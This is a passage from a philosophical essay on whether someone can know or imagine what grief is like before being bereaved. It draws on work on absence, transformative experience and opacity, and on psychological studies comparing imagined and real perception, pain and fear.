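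The differences can still mislead people badly. Cath repeats Helen Ngo's warning that white users of a simulation of everyday racism may decide that the slights are not so bad, because they lack the experience that makes the meaning of the slights clear. The woman could make a similar mistake if she found her imagined bereavement bearable for an hour and concluded that widows exaggerate.

### What a partial grasp can miss

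A critic might say that the friend has no partial knowledge of bereavement, only good knowledge of something else, such as losing a dog. Lee considers a similar objection, that someone who supposedly knows approximately what scarlet is like really knows exactly what red is like. Lee replies that people can think about a thing without knowing much about it, and that anyone reading about Ms. Scarlet has been thinking about scarlet, however inexactly. This shows that the friend can think about bereavement, but not that her sample matches anything the widow feels. If the sample doesn't match, the friend has a false belief and no silver knowledge, and she may be unable to tell.

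Even an accurate sample may leave out what matters most. Cath judges an imagining by how much of the real feeling it shares. In Cath's example, a perfect imagining of a summer's day in the park gets gradually worse as the grass turns lime green and the warmth of the sun disappears. But some felt qualities may matter more than others. The friend might correctly imagine the silence of the house and the bad nights, yet miss the one feeling that a widow would say made it grief.

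Aumann compares a missing feeling to a missing piece of a jigsaw puzzle. People can usually see the picture without it, but sometimes the piece is essential, as sound is for a deaf person who wants to imagine having a cochlear implant. The friend can't tell which pieces are essential by counting them or from her own position.

The feelings may also combine in ways she does not expect. Cath replies that he has never eaten a kiwifruit while walking down Sydney Road, but he has done each separately and knows fairly well what doing both would be like. He thinks the same holds for doing both while greatly elated, because he has been elated elsewhere and knows how it changes things. He admits that he may know nothing useful about doing both on psychedelic drugs, which he has never taken.

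So how well the friend can imagine grief depends on whether bereavement changes the rest of a person's experience as a familiar mood does or as an unfamiliar drug does. Cath adds that other people's testimony can warn her that the parts combine strangely. The warning is useful, but alone it gives her only bronze knowledge of how the combination feels.

A person can also mistake bronze knowledge for gold. The student may read twenty memoirs and talk about grief more fluently than most widows, and if a good book makes him cry, he may think he has felt what its author felt. Cath points out that listeners normally take someone who says "I know what it's like" to have had the experience, so people with partial knowledge should add "in part" or "to some degree". This stops the student from misleading other people, but not from misleading himself. Arguing with a widow who tells him he has got it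 wrong would be one sign that he has misled himself.

### What to say to the bereaved

Some philosophers think it is wrong even to try to imagine certain experiences. Kind quotes Laurence Thomas, who says that few things could be more insensitive than a man telling a woman who has been raped that he can imagine how she feels. Iris Marion Young recommends first assuming that one cannot see things as the other person does, and then listening. Kind observes that these arguments would show at most that people should not try, not that they cannot succeed. She also sees no conflict between imagining and listening, and suspects that good listeners imagine better because they have more information.

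Kind nevertheless thinks that "I know how you feel" is often the wrong thing to say, even when it is true. It can seem to deny that the other person's experience is at all unique, and it turns the conversation towards the speaker, so another widow may do better not to say it. Werner adds that the sentence is very unlikely to be true if it claims *full* knowledge of someone else's state, even when the speaker has been through the same kind of loss. Cath thinks that when someone who has only read about and imagined the experience says it, people hear a claim to have had the experience, which is absurd as well as arrogant.

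Understanding a loss also doesn't entitle someone to speak for the person who suffered it. Kind compares doing so to repeating a friend's clever point about politics at dinner before she can make it herself, which would annoy her even if she got the credit. Explaining a widow's grief to the other guests may likewise wrong her, even if the explanation is accurate.

Trying to share an experience can also look like a substitute for helping. At an Australian charity event in 2017, chief executives wore virtual-reality headsets to experience something of homelessness, and critics called it tone-deaf. Cath thinks such criticism can be fair even if the executives learned something, because nobody should need a headset to see that homeless people need help. Similarly, a widow may prefer a visitor who does the shopping to one who has spent time imagining her grief.

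Saying "I can't imagine what you're going through" avoids arrogance, and many bereaved people may be glad to hear it. But it can be a way of not trying to imagine their grief. A song in the musical *Hamilton*, about parents whose son has died in a duel, describes holding one's own child tight and pushing away "the unimaginable". If every visitor tells the widow that her grief is beyond imagining, she may reasonably conclude that nobody intends to think about it.

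Cath argues that people sometimes have a duty to try to learn what another person's experience is like, as when their partner lives with a serious disability, although the attempt may often fail and any success will be partial. Listening with sympathy is not enough, because the duty is to learn something. A widow's close friend plausibly has a similar duty. Kind allows that it can be reassuring to find that someone else understands, and cites Adam Smith's remark that nothing pleases us more than other people's fellow-feeling. The friend could say she imagines the evenings are the worst and ask whether that is right. If the widow says the mornings are worse, the friend should believe her and ask about the mornings.

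## Whether grief can be known before it is undergone

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know what grief is like before undergoing it. Grief lasts for months or years and keeps changing, so a description of one period doesn't cover the whole. If a widow tells a friend that the mornings are worst, the friend learns what her grief is like that month. By autumn, the mornings may be bearable and Sundays may be harder.

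### How grief unfolds

Unlike a burst of anger at a rude driver, grief is not a single state. Ratcliffe (2017), in *Grief and the Unity of Emotion*, points out that it can have all sorts of ingredients, changes markedly over time, and has gaps. A widower may spend an afternoon absorbed in mending a gate and feel nothing he would call grief, but nobody would say he had stopped grieving during those hours.

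Ratcliffe explains what makes all this one grief and not a string of separate feelings. In *Grief Worlds*, an MIT Press Reader interview about his book of the same name, he says that a grieving person is recognising and adapting to a profound disturbance in the structure of her life, which he also describes as a change in her experiential world. Sadness at the sight of a coat, panic over a tax return and irritation with a cheerful neighbour have little in common as feelings, but they can all belong to the same disturbance.

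Much of what changes for a widow is what she used to take for granted. Ratcliffe, quoted in *Meaningfulness and grief* (Matey, 2023), observes that even a project unrelated to one's partner can carry the sense that "I will be able to tell you about it". A widow who finishes such a project finds that she was counting on telling her husband about it.

Ratcliffe also discusses how people can know that someone is dead while the death still seems impossible. A widow may have registered the death and chosen the hymns, then hear a noise at the door and think her husband is home. In Ratcliffe's view, she comes to recognise her loss through grieving, rather than recognising it first and then grieving in response.

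If he is right, the woman in the armchair has the odd task of imagining being someone who has not yet taken in her partner's death, while she deliberately keeps that death in mind.

### How people feel an absence

In a 2002 study, 85 bereaved people wrote essays about what their loved one's death meant to them. The most common theme, which the researchers called "feeling the absence", appeared in 81 per cent of the essays. In *Absence experience in grief*, Richardson (2022) uses this finding to introduce an argument that people can feel an absence in several quite different ways.

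Some experiences of absence are fairly simple. One bereaved person kept expecting the dead person to appear in the bathroom while she brushed her teeth. The philosopher Anya Farennikova explains such experiences as a mismatch between what someone sees and a visual template in her memory, as when she looks at her desk and her laptop isn't there. Other absences aren't tied to a place. A son may miss a father who was usually travelling but could always be reached by phone. Someone may notice that a dead friend hasn't sent her a birthday greeting on Facebook, even if she never wanted one. The woman in the armchair can probably imagine such moments quite well, because she has missed people before.

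Bereaved people also say that the whole world seems empty, or that a part of them is missing. Richardson thinks they can mean this literally. She starts from the fact that people make other things possible for us. In George Eliot's novel *Silas Marner*, a lonely weaver adopts a little girl called Eppie. Because of her, he begins to look forward to things, takes an interest in his neighbours' families and starts looking again for herbs he once knew. Eppie affects how he experiences all these things, even when he isn't thinking about her.

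Richardson describes an imaginary couple, Amy and Ben. At the supermarket Ben pushed the trolley, reminded Amy to look at the list and packed the bags. At parties they mostly talked to other people, but each would turn up when the other was stuck in a conversation, and each noticed when the other's glass was empty. They had never agreed to do this and were hardly aware of it. After Ben dies, Amy knows he is dead but still has habits that depend on him. She forgets to look at the list. She sees an ugly painting at a party and means to point it out to him. She doesn't think to fill her own glass, and her conversations falter. Richardson says that Ben's absence "checks" these habits, much as an obstacle stops an arm stretched out in the dark.

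Many such checks, over time, can amount to an experience of the world as empty, even though it still contains plenty of things. Similarly, people may call a room empty after a burglary, even with the furniture still there, because everything that mattered has gone. If Amy thought of herself as sociable, her difficulties at parties may also make her feel that part of herself has gone. On this account, the emptiness is the broken, halting shape that her experience takes on over time, rather than an additional feeling.

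This would explain why bereaved people find the emptiness so hard to describe, since it is no single thing. It would also explain why the emptiness can fade. As the loss sinks in, Amy stops relying on Ben and has fewer habits for his absence to interrupt. Richardson allows that some people who say the world is empty may be speaking figuratively or describing something else. But the account fits the person who told researchers about "constant reminders of things done together now being done alone".

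### What one evening can reach

The woman in the armchair can imagine one of these checks. She can picture herself turning to show her partner an ugly painting, and perhaps feel a small jolt when she imagines that nobody is there. If Richardson is right, imagining this few-second episode more vividly cannot give her the emptiness, because the emptiness consists of many such moments spread over weeks of shopping, working and seeing friends. Her own habits also still work, since her partner answers if she calls out.

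The length of grief does not fully explain the woman's difficulty in imagining it. A widow recalls only a few moments from her first year, and we still say that she remembers the year. But she chooses those moments from a year she has lived through, so she may know that the afternoon in the supermarket was typical and that her collapse at the funeral was not. The woman imagining grief chose the call from the hospital, the funeral and the empty side of the bed because people think of them when they think of a death, but the call and the funeral would be over within a few weeks.

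She also doesn't know which of her habits would stop working if her partner died. She could learn a good deal by spending a week noting each time she relied on her partner, and the list would probably surprise her. She could use it to predict when grief was likely to disrupt her day, but not to learn how it feels when these interruptions go on for so long that they affect almost everything she does. For that she would need a similar experience. If she had once moved to a country where she couldn't speak the language, and every small errand had gone wrong for months, she could have some silver knowledge of bereavement, because she would know the constant disruption from her own life, although nobody had died.

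### Two claims about opacity

In their symposium *Devotion and the Opacity of Grief* (2026), Cholbi and Richardson disagreed about whether grief is "opaque". Michael Cholbi claims that it typically is, meaning that nobody can predict what a given episode of grief will be like. In *On knowing what it is like to grieve* (2026), Richardson attributes a stronger view to him, that nobody can know what it is like to grieve without grieving, even in principle.

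A person could accept Cholbi's claim about prediction and reject the view that Richardson attributes to him. Someone who has lost both parents and a brother knows what grief is like by any ordinary standard, but she may have no idea how she would grieve for her husband. Someone can also predict a good deal about a grief without knowing how it feels. For example, a doctor who has never lost anyone could use excellent records of other patients to predict correctly that a widow will sleep badly until March, feel worse around her wedding anniversary and go back to her choir in June.

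If grief is only unpredictable, the woman may have learned something that evening about what grief is like, even though her own grief could turn out quite differently. But if nobody can know what grief is like without grieving, she could have learned this only if she really grieved that evening.

### Why Cholbi thinks we should be glad

Cholbi argues that we should be glad we can't know our grief in advance, because this knowledge would undermine the devotion that makes many of our closest relationships so important. He accepts that it is natural to want this knowledge, since people might use it to reduce or even prevent their suffering.

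One way to fill in the argument is to suppose that the woman had a reliable forecast that after her partner's death she would have eleven terrible weeks and a difficult Christmas, and would be content again by the following summer. She could arrange time off work, choose a therapist and book a holiday for the twelfth week. Her partner would have some reason to feel hurt on discovering these plans, because being devoted to someone seems to involve not having worked out exactly how one would manage without them. A forecast of ten years' misery might do a different kind of damage, by giving her a reason not to become so attached.

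But people already make some preparations for each other's deaths. Couples write wills and buy life insurance, and nobody takes this as a sign that they are not devoted. A widow who remarries knows what it is like to lose a husband, and she may love her second husband as much as her first. Cholbi can reply that she still doesn't know how she would grieve for the second one. This is a fair defence of his claim about particular episodes of grief, but it leaves his argument with no reason to be glad of ignorance about grief in general. The woman could learn a great deal about what grief is like without putting her relationship at risk.

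The argument shows at most that it would be good for us if grief were opaque. It isn't evidence that grief is opaque, because that depends on what people can find out about grief before they undergo it.

### Unpredictability, bewilderment and surprise

Richardson notes that some philosophical and practical projects might seem doomed if grief were opaque, meaning that only grieving could teach someone what grief is like. A counsellor who had never grieved, for example, could not learn this from clients. Richardson considers whether the unpredictability, bewilderment and surprise of grief support the claim that it is opaque, and argues that these arguments fail.

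Someone who has lived on the west coast of Scotland for forty years knows what the weather there is like, including how changeable it is, even though she can't say whether it will rain next Thursday. Similarly, someone who knows that grief can come without warning, in a car park for example, knows something about what grief is like, even if she can't say when it will next come.

In a published conversation with Higgins, Ratcliffe says that many people find aspects of their own grief utterly bewildering, and that they often call it hard to articulate and difficult or impossible for others to comprehend. But if being bewildered by grief meant not knowing what it is like, these grieving people would not know either, and grieving would not help anyone find out. Their remark that others cannot comprehend their grief is better evidence for opacity, though it may sometimes reflect how little others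 have tried.

Surprise is harder to dismiss, and Matey quotes examples. Joan Didion, writing after her husband's death, called grief "a place none of us know until we reach it". C. S. Lewis, whose wife had died, asked, "How often will the vast emptiness astonish me like a complete novelty?"

Lewis's question suggests that a person can be surprised by something she already knows. The emptiness had evidently astonished him before and kept astonishing him, just as cold water can make someone gasp even if she swims in the sea every morning. Didion's surprise does seem to show that she had not known what grief would be like, but the reason she gives is that people who imagine a death do not look beyond the first few days or weeks, and misjudge even those. They expect a less severe shock and don't foresee the endless absence afterwards.

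Someone could correct at least part of this mistake by reading Didion and then trying to imagine the following February instead of the funeral. Didion thought that nobody could know the absence and meaninglessness beforehand. She and many others failed to foresee them, but that does not show that nobody can. Surprise may also be less common than memoirs suggest, since a widow who found grief much as she had expected has less reason to write one.

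None of this shows that people *can* know what grief is like before they grieve. Richardson also claims that opacity is not the best explanation of why grief is so hard to grasp. Her earlier work on absence offers another explanation, that much of what is distinctive about grief is spread thinly across ordinary activities. That makes grief hard for a widow to describe and for the woman to imagine, though both may partly succeed.

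### Whether being changed defeats imagination

A better argument for opacity might start from how much grief changes people. Markovic, in *Grief and other unchosen transformative experiences*, groups it with illness, accident and war as unchosen experiences that alter a person's values and outlook. *Transformative grief* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of change. A grieving person has to alter a large set of beliefs and desires, and her experience changes in a diffuse or global way. She also has to revise her practical identity, which Christine Korsgaard defined as "a description under which you value yourself", such as being somebody's wife. Finally, she has to face a condition that structures her whole life.

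The woman can foresee some of this. She can work out which of her beliefs and plans would lapse just by supposing that her partner had died. If the condition she would have to face is that anyone she depends on can die, she may already have faced it by thinking about it. The global change in experience is much harder to imagine, for the same reasons that make the emptiness Richardson describes hard to imagine.

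The woman cannot foresee her new practical identity, because it depends on choices she hasn't made yet. Markovic argues that people rebuild their lives after a loss by acting in their new circumstances and finding out what those circumstances now mean to them. A widow may have to go to several parties alone before she knows whether she is still someone who goes to parties. *Transformative grief* describes grieving as partly something people do and partly something that happens to them. Her inability to foresee this identity supports Cholbi's claim that nobody can predict a particular grief. But it doesn't show that she can't know what it is like to be rebuilding a life, which she may have done after losing a job or emigrating.

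Markovic's account suggests that the woman is likely to go wrong by imagining the party with the values she has now, as half of a couple. She finds it unbearable, but by the time she went, she might have become someone who enjoyed arriving alone. Her imagining is therefore probably less reliable about the second year than about the first week, when she would still have most of her present values.

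Matey thinks the change can come much sooner. Most transformative experiences give people new values, as when new parents find they would rather stay in at weekends. Grief often begins by taking values away. C. S. Lewis no longer saw why it mattered whether he shaved, and when he heard a clock strike, some quality had gone out of the sound. Matey calls such grief epistemically transformative, in Paul's sense, because she thinks nobody can know beforehand what it is like to lose their values in this way. She grants that not every grief involves this loss.

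Matey also argues that grief can show people how much meaning their ordinary lives had. She distinguishes *focal* awareness of what someone is attending to from *tacit* awareness of the background. Someone looking at a garden may be only tacitly aware of the sky. Similarly, a woman making breakfast for two attends to the eggs and not to her sense that breakfast is worth making. If her husband dies and that sense disappears, she is struck by its absence. In her mind, she goes back and forth between her present life and the life in which he is still alive. Matey argues that this contrast justifies the widow in believing that her old life had a meaning she had not fully appreciated.

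People with major depression can also find life meaningless, but Matey says that they do not generally gain this insight, because they have trouble imagining that things could be otherwise. She considers the objection that grief might teach people that their lives *never* had any meaning. She replies that this fits neither what most grieving people report nor their continuing sense that life would still be meaningful if the person had not died.

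If Matey is right about how people gain this insight, imagination can provide some of it without a death. A widow compares her present life with one she has to remember or imagine. The woman can make the same comparison in reverse by imagining tomorrow's breakfast without her partner. She might realise that she enjoys her work partly because she talks about it in the evening, and so learn something about what the meaning of her life depends on. Couples who wait a week for biopsy results that turn out to be clear often learn the same thing.

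She would still not know the flatness that Lewis heard in the clock. If she has ever been depressed, she may remember something similar, but Matey thinks a depressed person loses the ability to find anything significant, whereas a grieving person experiences the loss of meaning as depending on someone who is gone. The woman would have to imagine that difference.

Matey's evidence comes from memoirs, poems and a song by Tom Waits, and she argues that philosophers should take such testimony seriously. The testimony is good evidence that people often fail to notice what they have until they lose it, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have noticed, because few of the writers say they had tried.

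### Losses other than a death

The woman's chances also depend on how much grief over a death has in common with losses she has already been through. Ratcliffe and Richardson argue that grief over a death shares a structure with grief over other losses, such as injuries and diminished abilities. Matey adds lost faith and thwarted ambitions. She also cites Cholbi's remark that Fidel Castro was reportedly saddened by the death of Kennedy, whose administration had schemed to assassinate him forty-two times. In Matey's view, whether people grieve over something depends on the role it played in their lives, not on what sort of thing it was.

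In *Mourning a death foretold*, McCarroll and Yan (2024) explain one proposal about what all these losses share. People who fear wasps, heights or snakes all see them as dangerous, so philosophers call danger the *formal object* of fear. Ratcliffe and colleagues have suggested that the formal object of grief is a loss of significant life possibilities, those built into someone's projects, pastimes and commitments. A death takes away many of these possibilities, but so can a divorce or an injury that ends a dancer's career. If the proposal is correct, grief over a death has something in common with reactions to these other losses.

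*Grief and the limits of possibility* (2026) criticises this account, pointing out that people with few possibilities left to lose suffer some of the most profound grief. A woman of ninety whose husband dies after sixty-five years of marriage may have no plans beyond the weekend and still be devastated. The abstract on PhilPeople also mentions cases in which possibilities had already diminished before the loss.

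A defender could say that she has lost the possibility of wishing him good night. But the article argues that if "possibility" is broad enough to cover such cases, the account risks becoming uninformative. Someone who misses a bus has lost a possibility too. The alternative is to deny that all grief is about lost possibilities. On that view, many people may still grieve over them, but the woman should not judge how deep her grief would be by counting the plans she would have to cancel.

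Cholbi, in *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness*, holds instead that grief is about the loss of the relationship with the dead person as it was before the death. This fits the woman of ninety better, because her marriage may have been as important to her as ever, however little time was left. It also allows for similarities with other griefs, since a divorce too ends a relationship as it was.

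Neither account shows that these griefs *feel* alike. Someone afraid of a wasp and someone afraid of going bankrupt both see something as dangerous, but the two fears feel quite different. The woman may have grieved over a divorce and still be surprised by how it feels to grieve over a death.

The claim that nobody can know what grief is like without grieving is therefore stronger or weaker depending on what counts as grief. If grief over a divorce or a lost career counts, most adults have already grieved, and the claim excludes very few of them from knowing what grief is like. If only grief over a death counts, the claim is that nobody can work out what it is like from any other loss. Anyone who makes this much stronger claim has to explain why the common structure that Ratcliffe and Richardson describe doesn't help.

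### Grief before an expected death

Some people grieve for a person who is still alive. McCarroll and Yan cite the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann, who noticed this during the Second World War among the relatives of people in the armed forces. He described a patient so preoccupied with how she would adjust if her father or son were killed that she "goes through all the phases of grief". Researchers now mostly study such *anticipatory grief* in people caring for someone with dementia or a terminal illness.

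Much of what these carers grieve over has already happened. A review of studies of people caring for relatives with terminal cancer describes lost intimacy, lost time and a loneliness that deepens when the patient stops talking. Ratcliffe, whom McCarroll and Yan quote, argues that even future losses are partly present. Once a couple know that one of them does not have long to live, they have already lost the retirement they were planning.

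McCarroll and Yan think that carers bring these losses to mind through *mental time travel*, the ability to relive events from one's own past and imagine events in one's own future. A man whose wife no longer recognises him feels this as a loss because he remembers when she did. He can also picture the house after her death, and doing so can make him grieve now. They add that a person who imagines a future loss feels anticipatory grief only if they also think it is likely to happen. The woman in the armchair knew that her partner would die one day but had no reason to expect it soon, so on their account her crying was probably not anticipatory grief.

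Carers who grieve before a death seem to be a counterexample to the claim that nobody can know beforehand what grief is like. Matey replies that anticipatory grief is different from knowing what the grief after a loss will be like. She adds that people say the later grief is always different from what they anticipated.

Her distinction is good, but it supports only part of her argument. A carer who has grieved for two years does not show that someone can know what grief is like *without grieving*. Yet if he has really grieved, he knows a good deal about what grief is like while his wife is still alive, and he can use this knowledge to imagine what will follow. He is far better placed to do this than the woman in the armchair, because he has lived for months with losses that she only pictured for an evening.

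He may still be unprepared for some of what comes next. Caring for his wife has given him new habits that depend on her being there, such as waking at three to give her a tablet and listening for her breathing from the kitchen. He has grieved for her conversation and the holidays they used to take, but he has not grieved for these habits because he has not lost them yet, and he may go on waking at three after she dies.

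## How an imagined feeling compares with a felt one

The woman in the armchair cried over a loss that had not happened, unlike a man who grieves because his wife no longer recognises him. What she could learn about grief from imagining it depends on how closely her feeling resembled real grief. She also pictured a funeral, which is a little like seeing one, and researchers know far more about how picturing compares with seeing than about how imagined grief compares with real grief. Much of the evidence about her feeling is therefore indirect and comes from work on sight, pain and fear.

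### Fainter copies and other differences

Hume held that an idea differs from the impression it copies only in being less forceful and lively. He allowed that the two can come close, since ideas become very lively in dreams, fever and madness, and some impressions are so faint that people mistake them for ideas. If imagined grief is a fainter copy in this sense, it has the same quality as felt grief but is less intense.

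In his account of sympathy, also in the *Treatise*, Hume says that someone who notices the signs of another person's feeling forms an idea of it, and that this idea can become so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. On this view, the woman could start with only an idea of a widow's grief and end up grieving.

According to the review *Imagery*, Thomas Reid thought it nonsensical that sensation, memory, belief and imagination should differ only in strength. The example of grief supports his view. A man widowed six years ago may feel a slight pang as he passes a restaurant, and that pang is still grief. The woman who only imagined grief felt strongly enough to cry. If the two feelings differed only in strength, his weaker one would be the imagined one.

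Kind (2020), in *Imaginative Experience*, examines other proposals about how imagining feels different: that it is poorer than perceiving, that it depends on the will, and that it presents its object as not existing. Kind concludes that none is adequate. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, reach a similar conclusion from psychology. Imagining usually includes less sensory detail than perceiving, but the amount varies with the task. People can usually control what they imagine, but images also come to mind involuntarily, and people control their attention when they look at real things. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea suggest that the brain weighs several such clues together.

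Control is an especially poor test of whether the woman's feeling was imagined or felt. She chose to picture the hospital call, but she did not choose to cry, and she might have found it hard to stop.

### Whether her tears were grief

In *Fearing Fictions* (1978), the philosopher Kendall Walton describes a man called Charles who is watching a horror film in which a green slime comes towards the camera. Charles's heart pounds and he grips his chair, but he does not believe he is in danger and has no inclination to leave the cinema or warn anybody. Walton denies that Charles is afraid of the slime and calls his state "quasi-fear". By the same reasoning, the woman had quasi-grief, because she sobbed and her chest felt tight but she did not believe that anyone had died.

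Walton's argument is about whether the state counts as fear, and it doesn't settle whether the state feels like fear. An acquaintance theorist could accept that the woman had only quasi-grief and still ask whether it had the felt quality of grief.

Noël Carroll and Peter Lamarque replied that people can have real emotions about what they merely think of. Someone standing safely behind a railing may shudder at the thought of falling. Richard Moran pointed out that people also cringe at embarrassments long past and tremble after a near miss, and nobody supposes that they are only pretending. The woman's sadness seems real too, and more clearly so than Charles's fear, because her partner, unlike the slime, exists and will die one day. She can stay sad about that after she stops imagining the funeral.

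So she was probably sad, and her sadness was about a possibility. That is still different from grief over a death, just as trembling after a near miss is different from being hurt in a crash.

Imagined grief mainly lacks belief in the loss. In *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975), Colin Radford imagined a man who tells a harrowing story about his sister and then admits that he has no sister. The listener's distress depended on believing the story, so it ends, and the listener may become annoyed. The woman knew from the start that her own story was untrue, and she could end her distress by listening for her partner in the next room. A widow who listens for her husband hears nobody, and she also has to act on her belief that he is dead, by telling his mother and cancelling his appointments. Each of these tasks can set off the grief again.

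A new widow may feel numb even though she believes her husband has died, while another woman vividly imagines a death without believing in it. This suggests that belief adds more than liveliness, though Hume might disagree, because he thought that believing something is a livelier way of conceiving it.

Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco (2024), in *The nature of grief*, doubt that anyone can grieve for just a moment, because even a widow takes in the death only gradually. They draw on Wittgenstein, who remarked that it sounds odd to say someone felt deep grief for a second, and who compared feeling grief now with playing chess now. If someone moved a knight on one board, never returned to it, and moved a pawn on another board a few days later, we would eventually conclude that this person wasn't playing chess. By this standard the woman was not grieving, however she felt, because her tears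 were not part of a longer adjustment to a loss.

Her feeling might still have matched something a widow feels on a particular afternoon. Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco think that most or all of the experiences that make up grief also occur outside it. If they are right, the woman could more easily have felt part of what widows feel, but she learned less about what distinguishes grief.

### Mistaking a picture for an image

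In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall. Without telling them, she used a hidden lantern to project faint pictures of the same objects onto that spot, and none of them noticed. One said, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". According to Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?*, Perky concluded that images have "much in common with the perception of everyday life".

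Later experimenters found the effect less and less often, and some found the reverse. One reason may be that they tested each person many times, and people who suspect that a real picture may appear start looking for one. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, therefore gave each participant only one critical trial. They recruited 400 people online and kept 272 after excluding, among others, those who could not reliably see the test pattern. The participants looked at a flickering pattern like television static, imagined slanted stripes in it, and rated how vivid the stripes were from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, real stripes faded in until they were just about visible. These sloped the same way as the imagined stripes for some people and at right angles to them for others. The researchers then asked participants whether the screen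 had really shown stripes.

People were more likely to judge the real stripes to be real when they matched the ones they were imagining (41 per cent) than when they did not (25 per cent). If people discount whatever they are trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, they should have missed the matching stripes more often. Among those with matching stripes, the people who thought the stripes were real also rated their own imagery higher, averaging 3.1 against 2.2.

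Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment, with 339 people and no real stripes, to check whether people had simply rated the real stripes by mistake. Forty people still reported real stripes, and their imagery ratings were again higher, averaging 2.8 against 2.3 for the rest. The researchers concluded that what people see and what they imagine combine into one signal, which people judge to be real if it is strong enough. They suggest that Perky's volunteers may have set a higher standard for calling something real because, in 1910, hardly anyone would have expected a hidden projector. Her sample was also small enough that the result may have been a fluke.

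Dijkstra then led a brain-imaging study with a similar task, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*, 26 people lay in a scanner, imagined stripes and reported whether they also saw real ones, which were present half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising objects and faces, predicted whether people thought the stripes were real, even when they had only imagined them. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, another region, the anterior insula, seems to determine whether this activity passes a threshold. Researchers would need to stimulate the fusiform gyrus directly to find out whether its activity causes the judgement, and Dijkstra hopes to do so.

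People also seem to have little insight into these mistakes. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked participants how sure they were and found that their confidence did not distinguish what they had imagined from what was real.

In Nautilus' *The Fine Line Between Reality and Imaginary* (2021), Dijkstra wrote that an earlier result of this kind vindicated Hume. The result supports Hume's claim that imagining and perceiving can differ in strength along a single scale. But the stripes were so faint that people could barely see them, and that is when seeing is most like imagining. Nobody in these experiments confused a mental image with bright stripes in good light. If grief is similar, an imagined bereavement might resemble the widower's slight pang outside the restaurant and still be very unlike the first week after the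 death.

The experiments also tested whether people could tell that something was there, whereas the woman wanted to know whether a feeling she really had was the same as another feeling. She never thought that she was at a funeral.

Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) describes a study in which Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded single brain cells in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients looked at objects and then imagined some of them. In a region important for recognising objects, about 40 per cent of the recorded cells became active again during imagining, with similar responses. The team could reconstruct what a patient was imagining from these responses. Imagining therefore reuses much of what seeing uses, although most of the recorded cells did not reactivate.

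Which parts of an experience return may depend on what people imagine. A team led by Rodrigo Braga scanned eight people for more than 60 hours in total while they imagined scenes such as a child's birthday party. Neuroscience News' *Imagination Lives in the Brain's "Meaning Centers"* reports that imagining overlapped with perceiving mainly in areas that deal with whole scenes and meanings, and much less in areas that process raw sights and sounds. *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex* similarly found that when people imagined a knife, much of the emotional content survived but less of the sensory detail did. So the woman might have lost the smell of the hospital corridor but kept much of what made it frightening.

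### Felt pain and imagined injury

Pain is easier to study than grief, because experimenters can cause it safely and in measured amounts. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016), Krishnan, Woo and colleagues scanned 28 people while they felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on a forearm or foot. The same people looked at photographs of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies. On average, they rated the heat and the imagined injuries as about equally intense.

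Earlier work had identified a pattern of activity across the brain that tracks felt pain. In all 28 people, this pattern responded more to the strongest heat than to the mildest. It did not track imagined pain, since it responded more to the worst injuries than to the mildest in only 32 per cent of people. Krishnan and colleagues then found a second pattern that did track imagined pain. It distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest in everyone, but could not reliably distinguish strong heat from mild. Across the whole brain, the two patterns were almost uncorrelated.

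Krishnan and colleagues found that heat pain and imagined injury both activate the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, but with different detailed patterns within those regions. Many researchers had taken the overlap as evidence that felt and imagined pain share a basis. The team could also tell from the scans whether the pain was in an upper or a lower limb, with 93 per cent accuracy in both conditions. This information came from areas that map the surface of the body when the pain was from heat, but largely from areas that people use to think about minds when the injury was imagined.

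Seeing a photograph of a cut finger and imagining the pain differs in many ways from feeling heat on the forearm, and some of the difference between the brain patterns may come from these other differences rather than from imagination itself. Sun, Petre and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain*, made a closer comparison by studying felt and imagined pain at the same eight places on the body, scanning each of nine people for over seven hours. This time, imagined and felt pain shared detailed patterns across many regions, including some that respond to painful stimuli. But imagining pain in a particular place did not reliably reproduce the pattern specific to pain in that place. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people find it hard to imagine pain vividly.

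Even so, evidence about pain may exaggerate the gap between imagined and felt grief. A burn begins in the skin, and thinking about heat doesn't activate the nerves there. A widow's grief begins with what she knows, remembers and expects. The woman in the armchair was also using her memories and expectations, although she lacked the widow's knowledge of a death.

### Fear and sadness without pictures

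Imagining something frightening can make people feel afraid and arouse their bodies. *Mental imagery can generate and regulate acquired differential fear conditioned reactivity* reports experiments in which people learned to fear a simple visual pattern. Afterwards, imagining that pattern made them report more fear than imagining a safe one did. It also made their skin conduct electricity better, which indicates sweating and therefore bodily arousal.

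An imagined event seems to produce stronger emotion when people can picture it. In *The Critical Role of Mental Imagery in Human Emotion*, Emily Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson (2021) compared 22 people with aphantasia and 24 people with ordinary imagery. Participants read frightening stories in a dark room, for example about being chased by a shark, while electrodes measured their skin conductance. It rose steadily in people with imagery and hardly changed in people with aphantasia. When both groups looked at frightening photographs instead, their responses were similar. This suggests that people with aphantasia can feel fear as readily as anyone else, but that stories alone produce much less of it in them. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, they also report less sympathy for characters in stories and less intense emotion when they listen to music.

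If imagined sadness depends on mental imagery, a woman with aphantasia might picture nothing when she imagines her partner's death, feel little, and wrongly conclude that it would not upset her much. Her weak reaction would be due to her limited imagery and would be very little evidence of how she would grieve.

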